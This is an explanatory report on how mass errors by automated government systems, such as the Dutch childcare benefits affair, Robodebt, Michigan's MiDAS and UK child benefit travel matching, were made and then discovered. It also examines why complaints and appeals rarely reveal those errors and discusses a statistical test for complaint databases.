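Without the benefit, most families could not afford childcare after 1 September, so they did not pay the full year's costs. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the department considered that they had lost their entitlement for the whole year, including the months they had paid for, even though the department itself had caused the shortfall. In many cases it also reclaimed the benefit for 2012 or 2013. Investigators eventually concluded that the agency had not committed fraud.

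### The label "intent or gross negligence"

A parent who could not repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan. The department then set a monthly sum she could afford, and after two years it stopped collecting the rest, although for three more years it could deduct the remainder from her benefits and tax refunds. Officials refused such a plan if they thought the debt was due to "intent or gross negligence", and the parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments.

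Repaying a debt of €10,000 in two years takes €417 a month. A parent without the label who could spare €50 a month would have paid €1,200 over that time. A labelled parent who fell behind could lose her car or her home, debt counsellors could turn her away, and collection had in principle no end date.

Officials gave the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A common reason was that the parent had been late in reporting that childcare had ended, and often no second official reviewed the decision. When the government later examined a sample, it judged 94 per cent of the labels unjustified by the standards of 2020. Officials had therefore rarely established the guilt they assigned. Some of these parents may still have been at fault, because the 94 per cent includes cases in which officials had only failed to record or explain their reasons.

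A memo from February 2016 contained a proposal to give the label, without any check, to every parent who owed more than €3,000, in order to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The Tweede Kamer committee could not find out what happened to the proposal. The department did use some kind of threshold, and a threshold in euros mostly catches people with low incomes, because they received the most benefit. Officials can apply a rule like that by hand as uniformly as a program can.

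In a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) treats parents who suffered only from the label as a separate group, because the demands for repayment were in principle correct and the wrong was refusing them a payment plan.

### What the risk model did

With the computer system it introduced in 2011, the department could check many more applications before paying. A self-learning risk classification model selected the applications to check. It was trained on past applications marked correct or incorrect to identify which combinations of several dozen indicators were associated with errors. Officials then checked the selected applications by hand and could ask the parents for more documents.

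One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this use of nationality was improper and discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018, and it later fined the tax authority.

The model did not calculate debts or reclaim benefits. Officials had adopted the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, two years before the new system arrived. The CAF 11 investigation began with tips. A team of investigators analysed them, and visits to childminders followed. Without the model, the department would still have had the rule, the fraud label and the courts' support.

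The rule made any check dangerous, so it mattered whom the model selected. Childcare benefit has many conditions, and a strict inspector could find a flaw in the papers of many honest families. A parent with a €300 gap could lose her whole €10,000 if the model flagged her, while a parent with the same gap kept hers if nobody checked. If nationality raised the chance of selection, foreign parents ran a greater risk of ruin for the same mistakes. Unlike in the earlier example of unequal selection, a check could lead to a demand far out of proportion to the error, so the model could add discrimination to the harm the rule caused.

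### How appeals strengthened the rule

A parent first had to object to the department itself. The CAF 11 families lodged 390 objections, but the department had not told them in its letters which documents were missing or inadequate, so they had little to argue against. The department exceeded the legal time limit for 41 per cent of the objections, by an average of 18 months. The officials who handled objections were not independent enough of those who had made the first decision.

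Parents could then appeal to the district court, and after that to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State. S. E. Zijlstra, a law professor, traced the Division's rulings for the Tweede Kamer committee. Under the central provision, Article 26 of the general act on income-related benefits, a person owes "the entire amount" if a revision leaves an amount to recover. In a housing benefit case in 2008, the Division held that the act gave the department no power to waive recovery. In 2011 it held that the department could not reduce the amount either.

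Article 3:4 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act forbids decisions that harm a person out of proportion to their purpose. But the article requires officials to weigh the interests at stake only as far as other legislation allows. The Division read Article 26 as leaving nothing to weigh, so it never asked whether a demand was proportionate, however large. Zijlstra concluded that the Division had not applied even a light form of proportionality review.

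Further rulings extended the rule. In July 2011 the Division held that a childcare contract without an hourly price, the number of hours and a duration did not count as a contract, and so gave no right to benefit. In 2013 it held that a parent who paid his own 2008 and 2009 contributions that year had paid too late.

The rulings also affected parents who had never gone to court. In 2012 Weekers wanted to let the parents in an earlier group case, known as Appelbloesem, pay only the contributions they had missed. On 19 December the Division upheld full recovery in another case. His officials then advised him that the law left no other option, and he gave way. According to the Venice Commission, some parents won in the district courts, but the tax authority appealed and the Division confirmed the all-or-nothing rule.

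Judges who had adopted the department's rule repeated its error on appeal. They asked whether the parent had proved every payment, found that she had not, and upheld the demand for repayment. Each judgment then became a precedent for later cases.

Unlike the first-tier rulings in Australia, these judgments were public, but for years hardly anyone wrote about them. Zijlstra found no criticism of the strict line in legal journals before 2018, and only two authors who criticised it before the court changed course. One was Scheltema, who presented his €300 example in an April 2019 lecture whose audience included members of the Division.

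Later that month the Division refused to let the department reclaim a whole year's benefit over a gap of €115.44 in a bill of €11,891. On 23 October 2019 it abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two judgments, although the wording of the law it relied on had not changed. It now held that Article 26 obliged the parent to pay what the department claimed but did not oblige the department to claim everything, and that a parent who had paid part of her costs could be entitled to part of the benefit.

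The department had defended the rule as a deterrent, arguing that parents who stood to lose only the excess might overstate their costs and hope that nobody checked. The judges saw the point of that argument, but did not think it justified denying all benefit to someone who had clearly paid part of the bill. Repeated cases had at first entrenched the rule, but the judges said they changed their minds partly because the many cases they had seen over the years had shown them how serious the financial consequences were. The family in one of the two cases faced a demand for €34,566. The judges also cited the ombudsman's 2017 report and research on problem debt.

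Lawyers disagree about how much freedom the Division had before 2019. A. T. Marseille, a professor of administrative law, found nothing in the provisions that ruled out partial awards, although he thought the reversal took some strained reasoning. Eva González Pérez, who represented CAF 11 parents, blames the department. She sees signs of moderation in rulings from 2013 onwards, but Zijlstra replies that the district court decisions she cites do not alter the Division's hard line. On balance, the judges had a choice, since the state's lawyer had seen room for proportional awards in 2009 and the judges found it in the same legislation ten years later.

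Ministers also had a choice, since earlier governments could have changed the legislation at any time. In 2014, tax officials suggested that the department reclaim only the missing contribution. Officials at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare policy, did not want to change the rules, and no concrete proposal reached either minister. On 9 October 2019, two weeks before the judgments, the two responsible state secretaries decided to work out a system of proportional awards, which took effect on 25 December.

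### The ombudsman's report on one agency

The National Ombudsman's investigation began in February 2016, when a lawyer complained that the department was taking too long over seven objections from three clients. She pointed out that other families faced the same delays, and the ombudsman widened the inquiry to all 232 families.

On 8 March 2017 one of the CAF 11 families won in the Council of State. The Division held that the department had broken the rules by stopping the benefit mid-year, and that it had to assess the months before the stop separately. Five days later Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the department, sent its managers a memo recommending compensation for the whole group. The managers decided to reassess the families one by one instead. In May González Pérez received another request for documents, and she later suspended the talks. She told the Tweede Kamer committee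 that the department did not really carry out the judgment until December 2019.

The ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published his report in August 2017. He found that the department had acted disproportionately and treated the parents unfairly, and he recommended an apology and compensation. He also warned of a pattern, because he had already criticised the same department for leaving 3,745 families without a different benefit for three to six months. But his inquiry covered only one agency's clients, and it did not examine the requirement to pay the full year's costs, which was harming parents all over the country.

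In its reply, the Belastingdienst (2017), the Dutch tax authority, accepted that it had struck the wrong balance. It said that it had stopped cutting off benefits during investigations in July 2016, that it would reassess the cases individually, and that parents who believed they had suffered damage could ask for compensation in writing. It also said that about half the group still had no right to the benefit after reassessment. That figure reflects less badly on the parents than it seems to, because a parent who failed a single condition still got nothing under the reassessment. It was also far below the 80 per cent that officials had assumed.

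Ministers and senior officials regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case they had already dealt with. In September 2017 the state secretary for finance, Eric Wiebes, told parliament there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary damage, an answer he later called idiotic. Jaap Uijlenbroek, the head of the tax authority, admitted to the committee that he could have asked whether there were other such cases. His department had received a finding about a whole group and responded with individual remedies, for which parents again had to apply.

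Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the ombudsman later repeated his request for a solution for the families, after another of them had gone to the Council of State. The breakthrough came in June 2019, when officials told the new state secretary, Menno Snel, that the evidence for treating these parents as potential fraudsters was too thin. Questions from journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws had prompted the officials to re-examine the case. Snel wanted to compensate the parents, but the government feared setting an expensive precedent and first asked an outside committee for advice. By 24 December 2019 the department had paid 280 of the 287 parents then counted in the case.

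### Inquiries into all three branches of government

The parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. It found that administrative judges had neglected their duty to protect individuals and, until October 2019, had reasoned away the principles meant to protect people in need. Although the lower house had not asked the committee to examine parliament's role or the use of nationality in risk profiles, the committee criticised lawmakers for passing rigid legislation without a hardship clause. In January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte apologised and his government resigned.

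The lower house then asked the Venice Commission whether Dutch law protected citizens well enough. The Commission found serious and systemic shortcomings in all branches of government. It also judged that "eventually the rule of law mechanisms did work", according to the Council of Europe's media release *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021). Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021), a post on a constitutional law site, criticised the opinion as evasive.

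The Commission's reassurance is only partly convincing. Parliament used its power to question ministers under oath, and the court corrected itself, but a few persistent lawyers, journalists and members of parliament forced them to act. By then, objection and appeal, the remedies open to every parent, had produced years of judgments in the department's favour.

### Why an Australian remedy would not have worked

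Australian officials avoided binding rulings on Robodebt, while the Dutch tax authority sought them and appealed when it lost, because the highest court supported its position. A single binding judgment would probably have ended Robodebt in 2017. The Dutch department had binding judgments by 2012, and they prevented Weekers from treating parents more leniently.

Dutch officials had less need to hide the legal position, because the department could have shown a judge every document and still won. They were not always open, however. The Venice Commission notes that they seem to have withheld general instructions from the files they gave the courts, and parliament did not receive the full Palmen memo until December 2020.

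The two groups also differed in what they could prove. An Australian with payslips could show that she owed nothing, but the Dutch parent in Scheltema's example really could not account for €300. Because the facts in her file were correct, a new review would have helped her only if the reviewer was also willing to question the rule.

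## How much can complaints reveal when almost nobody complains?

Carney could rule on income averaging in 2017 only because somebody had challenged a debt at the tribunal, which very few people did. When oversight depends on complaints, overseers learn about an error mainly from the people who come forward, so it matters how many do and whether anyone compares their cases.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

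The best-known defence of relying on complaints is McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a reply to critics who thought that Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work for violations on its own initiative. In a "fire alarm" system, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, object to them and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer fire alarms. On patrol, Congress spends much of its time on decisions that harmed nobody and can miss the ones that did. With alarms, it learns which decisions people object to, and those who complain bear much of the cost.

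In Australia, an ombudsman's own-motion investigation is a patrol, which looks for errors without waiting for a complaint, and an appeal to the tribunal is an alarm, which someone has to raise. The argument for alarms depends on people raising them, and Hall and Miler (2008) restate it as claiming that dissatisfied interests will "invariably" do so. That is plausible for a trade association whose staff follow an agency's work all year, but much less plausible for a former student who receives one unexpected letter. If people like her rarely complain, a year with few complaints is no evidence that the agency is deciding cases correctly.

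### From injury to complaint

People drop out at every step on the way to a complaint. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, call the steps naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognising that an experience was an injury. Blaming means holding someone else at fault and believing something could be done about it. Claiming means telling the person or organisation responsible and asking for a remedy. A dispute begins only when the other side rejects the claim, and a long delay can count as a rejection.

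In one of their examples, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers began to see their breathing as a problem.

Felstiner and colleagues argue that most people drop out early, and that naming, or recognizing that one has been harmed, may matter more than any later decision. Reforms that make courts cheaper therefore mainly help people who already have a dispute, and may widen the gap between them and everyone else. Australia's free tribunal review has the same weakness, because it helps only people who already believe their debt is wrong and have the stamina to get through the agency's own review first.

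The steps do not always come in order. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* draws on 572 articles that use or cite the framework. Institutions, politics, culture and conversations with other people all influence whether a problem becomes a legal case. A person who deals with an agency only through a website has fewer of those conversations.

Automation makes each step towards a complaint harder. A government letter that states a debt to the cent looks like the result of a careful check. Someone who worked irregular shifts five years ago and has lost the payslips may well decide that she filled in a form wrongly, and never see the debt as an injury. If she suspects the figure is wrong, the letter may not show how the agency calculated it. Because she sees only her own letter, she can't tell whether the error is specific to her file or comes from a rule the system also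 applies to others.

According to Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), any interested Australian could know by 2018 that a program was raising these debts, but the department kept secret how the program worked. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require agencies to disclose that they use programs to make significant decisions with personal information. Carney notes that they will not have to disclose how the programs work.

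Even a correct explanation of a decision may not be enough to support a challenge. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She understands the decision but cannot verify the score, test what would have changed it or produce evidence against it.

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, challengers with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and challengers with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart coded the cases alone and warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring, so it does not prove that access helps challengers win. In one of the successful cases, the American employment regulator reached a US$365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. The regulator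 could show this by comparing results across applicants, whereas each applicant had seen only a rejection.

### One debt in 2,000

Carney calculated that one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. He says this is the first calculation of its kind in the world. Such a rate normally can't be calculated because nobody knows how many decisions were wrong, but the Robodebt class action supplied that number.

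The rate varies a little with what is counted, but it is below one debt in a thousand on each of these counts. Carney puts it at 5 in 10,000 in a University of Sydney interview, *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023). The Department of Social Services counted 424 rulings against averaging, or about one for every 1,870 of the 794,000 debts. Adding the 114 decisions that accepted averaging raises the rate to about one in 1,500.

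The department's procedures partly explain this. A person first had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider, although no law required that step. She then had to apply for a formal internal review. The department gave itself 49 days to complete the review but sometimes took much longer. It also refused or delayed the formal decision she needed to go to the tribunal. Each stage took time and nerve, and Carney cites research that such burdens are likely to fall hardest on people who know least about dealing with officials.

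The figure covers only the tribunal. Nobody knows how many people asked for an internal review, because the department did not tag Robodebt cases. Some of those people probably had their debts corrected at that stage, so more than one person in 2,000 must have objected. But objections handled within the department could not alert anyone outside it.

### Denied medical claims in the United States

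American health insurance has better statistics on appeals. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that people buy on the federal website HealthCare.gov. The insurers denied about 85 million claims for care from providers in their own networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about one in 320, and insurers upheld 66 per cent of those. At least 5,881 claims then went to an independent reviewer, the nearest equivalent to the Australian tribunal. That is about one denial in 14,000, although not every type of claim qualifies for independent review.

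Many patients do not know that they can appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40 per cent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to do so, and 51 per cent were unsure.

Patients are much more likely to appeal under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover older and disabled Americans and often require approval before treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals in 2024, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Of the 2024 appeals, 80.7 per cent succeeded at least in part. Doctors may account for some of the higher appeal rate, because they have their own reasons to want a treatment approved.

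People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among the other refusals may be lower than four-fifths. But nobody appealed about 3.6 million of the insurers' 4.1 million refusals. If only one in ten of those was wrong, that would be about 360,000 errors, nearly as many as the roughly 380,000 that appeals corrected.

The categories that HealthCare.gov insurers must report do not separate decisions by software from decisions by people, so these figures cannot confirm or refute what patients allege in lawsuits about algorithmic denials.

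### When a wrong rule produces no case

Suppose that each wronged person has a probability p = 0.0005 of reaching the tribunal, which is Carney's rate, and that people decide independently. If a faulty rule wrongs N people, the chance that the tribunal never hears of it is

(1 − p)^N.

If each affected person independently has a 0.05 per cent chance of bringing a case, the chance that an error affecting 1,000 people produces no cases is 0.9995^1,000, or about 61 per cent. The chance of two or more cases, the fewest that could reveal a repeated error, is only about 9 per cent. An error has to affect about 6,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of producing even one case.

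With 794,000 debts, the expected number of cases is 397, and the chance of none is practically zero. Real appeals are not independent, because one newspaper story or an active legal centre can prompt dozens of them. Still, a very large error is almost certain to produce some complaints, and the difficulty is connecting them.

The 397 cases were spread over four years, or about 100 a year, in a tribunal that made about 13,000 decisions annually. If 100 members had shared the work evenly, each would have seen about one a year. In the University of Sydney interview, Carney says that the government did not tell all tribunal members about the rulings against Robodebt or mention them in later cases. A member who doubted an averaged debt could easily have thought it was an isolated case.

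The appeals did not reveal the connection either. One person might say that she had lost her payslips and another that the department had her employment dates wrong, though the department had calculated both debts the same way. When the Royal Commission wanted to count the tribunal's Robodebt cases, staff had to search the debt files by hand for long runs of identical fortnightly earnings, a likely sign of averaging. Carney says this took vast departmental resources. A simple database search would have been enough if the department had recorded on each file which method produced the debt.

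### Comparing notices in public

Sometimes the people affected see for themselves that their cases are connected. Robodebt recipients and their supporters campaigned on social media under the name #NotMyDebt, but ministers deflected the pressure.

Researchers call it everyday algorithm auditing when ordinary users find a system's faults together. In 2020, for instance, Twitter users uploaded pictures containing a white face and a Black face to see which one the site's automatic cropping kept. Twitter's own tests later showed a modest bias towards white faces.

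Benefit recipients cannot run that experiment freely, as Twitter users could, because making up a claim to test the program would be fraud. They can only compare real letters, which contain details of their income that many would prefer not to publish. Public complaints also don't reveal how many debts are wrong, since a hundred angry posts might come from 200 wrong debts or from 200,000.

### Testing reports as they arrive

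A central database of complaints could supply the missing comparison. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test for such a database. People who believe a system has harmed them send in reports, and after each one the test checks whether any group is reporting disproportionately often.

The administrator must know each group's share of everyone who dealt with the system, μ⁰, and observes its share of the reports, μ. For a chosen factor β, the test compares two hypotheses:

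H₀: μ < βμ⁰

H₁: μ > βμ⁰

If a group makes up 10 per cent of loan applicants and β is 1.75, the question is whether that group sends more than 17.5 per cent of the reports.

A group could exceed that threshold merely because its members complain more readily. To allow for this, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that a person suffers harm. They write ρ_G for the same ratio within group G, and assume that ρ_G is at most b times ρ. The aim is a lower limit on the relative risk, RR, which is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate in the whole population. Since the rate of harm equals the rate of reporting divided by the report-to-incidence ratio,

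RR = [Pr(report | G) / Pr(report)] × (ρ / ρ_G).

By assumption, the last factor is at least 1/b. By Bayes' rule, the factor in square brackets equals Pr(G | report) / Pr(G), which is μ/μ⁰. If the test has correctly found that μ/μ⁰ is at least β, then

RR ≥ β/b.

In their example, no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 25 per cent above average, so b = 1.25. A group that sends at least 1.75 times as many reports as its size would predict then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning its members suffer the harm at least 40 per cent more often than average.

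An administrator who checks after every report also gets many chances to be misled by luck. Dai and colleagues try several tests that allow for this. One works like a series of bets against H₀. The group starts with a score of 1. Each report from a member multiplies the score by 1 + λ(1 − βμ⁰), and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − λβμ⁰. The size of the bet, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it as reports come in.

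If βμ⁰ is 0.12 and λ stays at 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the score by 1.44, and each other report multiplies it by 0.94. When the group sends 12 per cent of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.12 × 1.44 + 0.88 × 0.94 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. When it sends 20 per cent, the score typically grows by about 2.4 per cent with each report.

When H₀ is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the administrator checks it. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 115 groups below 10 per cent, the administrator waits until a score reaches 115/0.1 = 1,150. The group that sends 20 per cent of the reports would reach that score after sending about 300.

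### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first ran their tests on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2, and took the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk, and Dai and colleagues think their method might have found this with less data.

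It helped that Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to look for, as doctors at the time might have known from early case studies. It also helped that manufacturers and health professionals have to report to the database, so it did not depend on patients alone.

They had no database of mortgage complaints, so they simulated one from 2019 applications to three of the largest American lenders. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried different assumptions about which refused applicants would report. The table shows the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

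| Who reports | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | Flagged group's true relative risk | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | Flagged group's true relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mainly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test at least eleven times slower. Since an administrator can validly rerun the test with a higher β, Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low value.

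The groups the test flagged had suffered more, even where the assumption about reporting was badly wrong. When everyone refused a loan sent a report, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.3 times the average. With β at 1.2, the guaranteed relative risk was 1.2/2.3, or about 0.5, which is too low to guarantee any extra harm. The actual relative risk was 1.65, but that result depended on the pattern of refusals in these data. A faster test, whose guarantee is only approximate, did worse in one setting, where the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05.

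### Errors that the test would miss

The mortgage simulation assumed that people report far more often than they appeal. In the table's first row, 90 per cent of refused applicants with healthy finances sent a report. At Robodebt's rate of one in 2,000, it would take nearly 1.3 million wronged applicants to produce 638 reports. More people would probably fill in a short online form than go to a tribunal, but Dai and colleagues leave open how people would use such a system in practice.

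Some groups may also be less likely than others to report harm. If a group suffers a harm twice as often as average but its members are half as likely to report it, the group files reports at the average rate and the test finds nothing. Welfare recipients who struggle most with official procedures are likely to be in this position. Dai and colleagues' guarantee covers groups that report too readily, but a group that reports too little goes unflagged.

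An error that harms every group equally does not show up either, because each group's share of the reports then matches its share of the population. Robodebt came close to this. Averaging threatened everyone without stable fortnightly earnings, about 93 per cent of recipients by Carney's figures. Even if they had sent every report, their share of the reports would have been only 1/0.93, or about 1.08, times their share of recipients. A test with β at 1.2 could never have flagged them. A plain count of complaints would have been more useful, as it was to the ombudsman in 2017.

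## How were other mass errors by automated systems found?

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair became national scandals, so they may be a poor guide to how repeated errors are usually found. Four other cases allow a comparison. Michigan accused unemployed people of fraud, Australian agencies counted pay in the wrong fortnight and, in a separate case, unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments, and the UK tax authority stopped child benefit for families who seemed to have emigrated. In each case the error came from a rule or data match that people had set up, not from a model trained on data.

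### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. The system ran without human backup until 7 August 2015, according to the trade magazine Government Technology. It also reviewed claims from as early as 2007. The local television station FOX 17 reported in *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) that some innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars.

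The agency averaged income, as Robodebt later did, but over a quarter instead of a year. Suppose a worker earned $1,300 a week for seven weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six weeks of the quarter. Her $9,100 averages $700 a week over the 13 weeks, so she appears to have been earning while she claimed. The agency would accuse her of fraud, although she had reported everything correctly.

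State of Michigan figures show that 4,955 fraud cases from this period went through the appeals process, while in 62,784 others the accused did not appeal. The appeal rate was therefore about 7 per cent, roughly 150 times the share of Robodebts that reached the tribunal. An accusation of fraud gives people a stronger reason to appeal than a debt letter does. Even so, the program ran for 22 months, because each appeal settled only one case. In FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a claimants' representative described travelling to hearings with people who had taken time off work, only to have the case dismissed on arrival. The state's backlog of appeals of all kinds passed 26,000 in April 2015, a warning sign that was not visible in any single file.

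The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. By then FOX 17 was reporting on people the agency had wrongly accused, and some of the accused had sued. It is hard to say which of these led the agency to stop. The state auditor general's reports could not have been the cause because they were published later, in February and April 2016, but the audit may already have been under way.

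Establishing how bad the error was took much longer. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that 93 per cent of the cases the state had rechecked so far were wrong. A member of Congress, Sander Levin, then called for a full review. The agency acknowledged that MiDAS had falsely accused about 20,000 people when it ran on its own.

The agency also rechecked about 28,000 cases in which its staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72 per cent of those reversals were due to wage averaging, which the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but most of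 the remaining errors arose because staff relied on the same averaged figures.

### Pay counted in the wrong fortnight

Australia's "income apportionment" was a less obvious error. Centrelink used the person's payslip instead of estimating from a yearly total. But the payslip's dates often did not match Centrelink's benefit fortnights, so Centrelink spread the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered.

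Suppose a shop worker's pay period straddles two benefit fortnights, and she earns A$600, all in the week that falls in the first fortnight. The law then in force counted income in the fortnight when she first earned, derived or received it. Under the simplified rule used earlier for Robodebt, which cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above A$200, she should lose A$200 in the first fortnight and nothing in the second. Apportionment splits the income evenly, with A$300 in each fortnight, and cuts each payment by A$50. She is therefore overpaid by A$150 in the first fortnight and underpaid by A$50 in the second.

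Few recipients could have spotted this error, because they would have had to compare their shifts with two calendars and know how the Act treated the difference. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the agencies had misread the Act in this way from at least 2003 until 7 December 2020, when the law changed.

The public learned of the error only after it had ended. A statement by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2023) cites press reports from 2021 about tribunal rulings that cast doubt on the agency's method, so a few people's appeals did expose the error, with the help of journalists who read the rulings. According to The Daily Aus' *Centrelink could waive 100,000 debts*, Services Australia paused its reviews of affected debts in 2021, but the agencies did not notify the ombudsman until February 2023. He opened an own-motion investigation on 14 March, which his office could have done two years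 earlier based on the newspaper reports.

By then about 13,000 debts were on hold, and the agency had identified about 87,000 other files that the error might have affected. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Submission Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment Technical Changes No.2 Bill 2025* points out that some people had criminal convictions connected with debts calculated this way. The legal consequences took years to settle after the practice ended, as the Chaplin test case showed.

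### A cancellation that was no longer automatic in law

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises Australian job seekers who miss appointments or other obligations, had several errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces one almost month by month.

A person who repeatedly misses obligations enters a penalty stage, in which she loses four weeks of income support for a third failure. An officer at Services Australia first decides whether she had a reasonable excuse. If the officer records that she did not, the program cancels her payment at once. This was lawful until April 2022, because under the Act the government "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so someone also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for instance when a person had missed a morning appointment but turned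 up later the same day.

The program kept cancelling payments in the same way. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which had drafted the change, believed it only described existing practice. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew cancellations were automatic. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording, and never considered what it meant for the software. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" while the bill was still a draft, and called a meeting about its questions critically important. It then accepted DEWR's answer that no processes would change.

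Both agencies checked the quality of decisions, but against policies that already assumed the cancellations were lawful. The ombudsman thought Services Australia's checks were unlikely to have caught the mistake. These checks had the same weakness as rerunning the faulty program in the million-case example.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, while they were advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, nearly ten months after the first warning, without a public announcement. After the pause, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments under a related provision. The ombudsman learned of the problem in late November. He accepted that DEWR's position in September 2023 was unclear, but found that the March draft gave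 it enough reason to stop. In his view, DEWR had left job seekers to bear the risk that it was acting unlawfully.

The error affected 964 people, so few that at Robodebt's rate of appeal, probably none would have appealed to the tribunal. Many were also badly placed to complain. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, against 16 per cent of people using the employment service over a similar period. Nearly a quarter were recorded as having difficulties such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. The ombudsman also found that the agencies' information on reviews and complaints was vague and incoherent.

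DEWR staff found other errors in the same system without waiting for complaints. In April 2020 its IT team identified a fault that had kept people in the penalty stage for too long since the framework's launch in July 2018. A similar fault followed, and together the two affected 1,165 people. The repairs introduced a third error, which affected 73 people before staff caught it during regular checks in February 2024. In May 2024, staff compared the written rules with what the software did and found a fourth error, which was almost six years old and had affected 88 people.

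Staff found a fifth, the wrongly counted 28-day deadline, in September 2024. It gave people two days less to get back in touch before they lost their payments. Finding an error did not guarantee a quick repair. In July 2023, three years after the IT team identified the first fault, the department's assurance staff were still uncovering wrong penalties that the fault had caused.

Later scrutiny revealed more problems. In March 2025 the welfare council ACOSS reported that DEWR had paused further penalties because of failures affecting more than 10,000 people. That June Deloitte, the consultancy DEWR had hired to examine the software, could give no assurance that the software's decisions were sound. DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* lists a decision of 19 October 2026 to resume some of the paused elements.

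### British families who had not left

Child benefit in the United Kingdom goes to about 6.9 million families, and claimants normally have to live in the country. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, wanted to find people who had moved abroad without reporting it. The Home Office checked claimants against airline passenger records and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks.

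The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes known flaws in the records. The records included people who had booked a flight but stayed at home. They did not cover trains, ferries or the land border with Ireland, so someone who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin seemed never to have returned. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* gives the example of Sharna Vincent, whose family had to abandon a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of serious illness. Two years later she received a letter from HMRC.

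HMRC knew that the travel data could not settle where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs of continuing work in the UK, which removed 12 per cent of the matches. Those staff were not available when HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025, so it used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The data also went back five years instead of one, an unplanned change that HMRC noticed only later.

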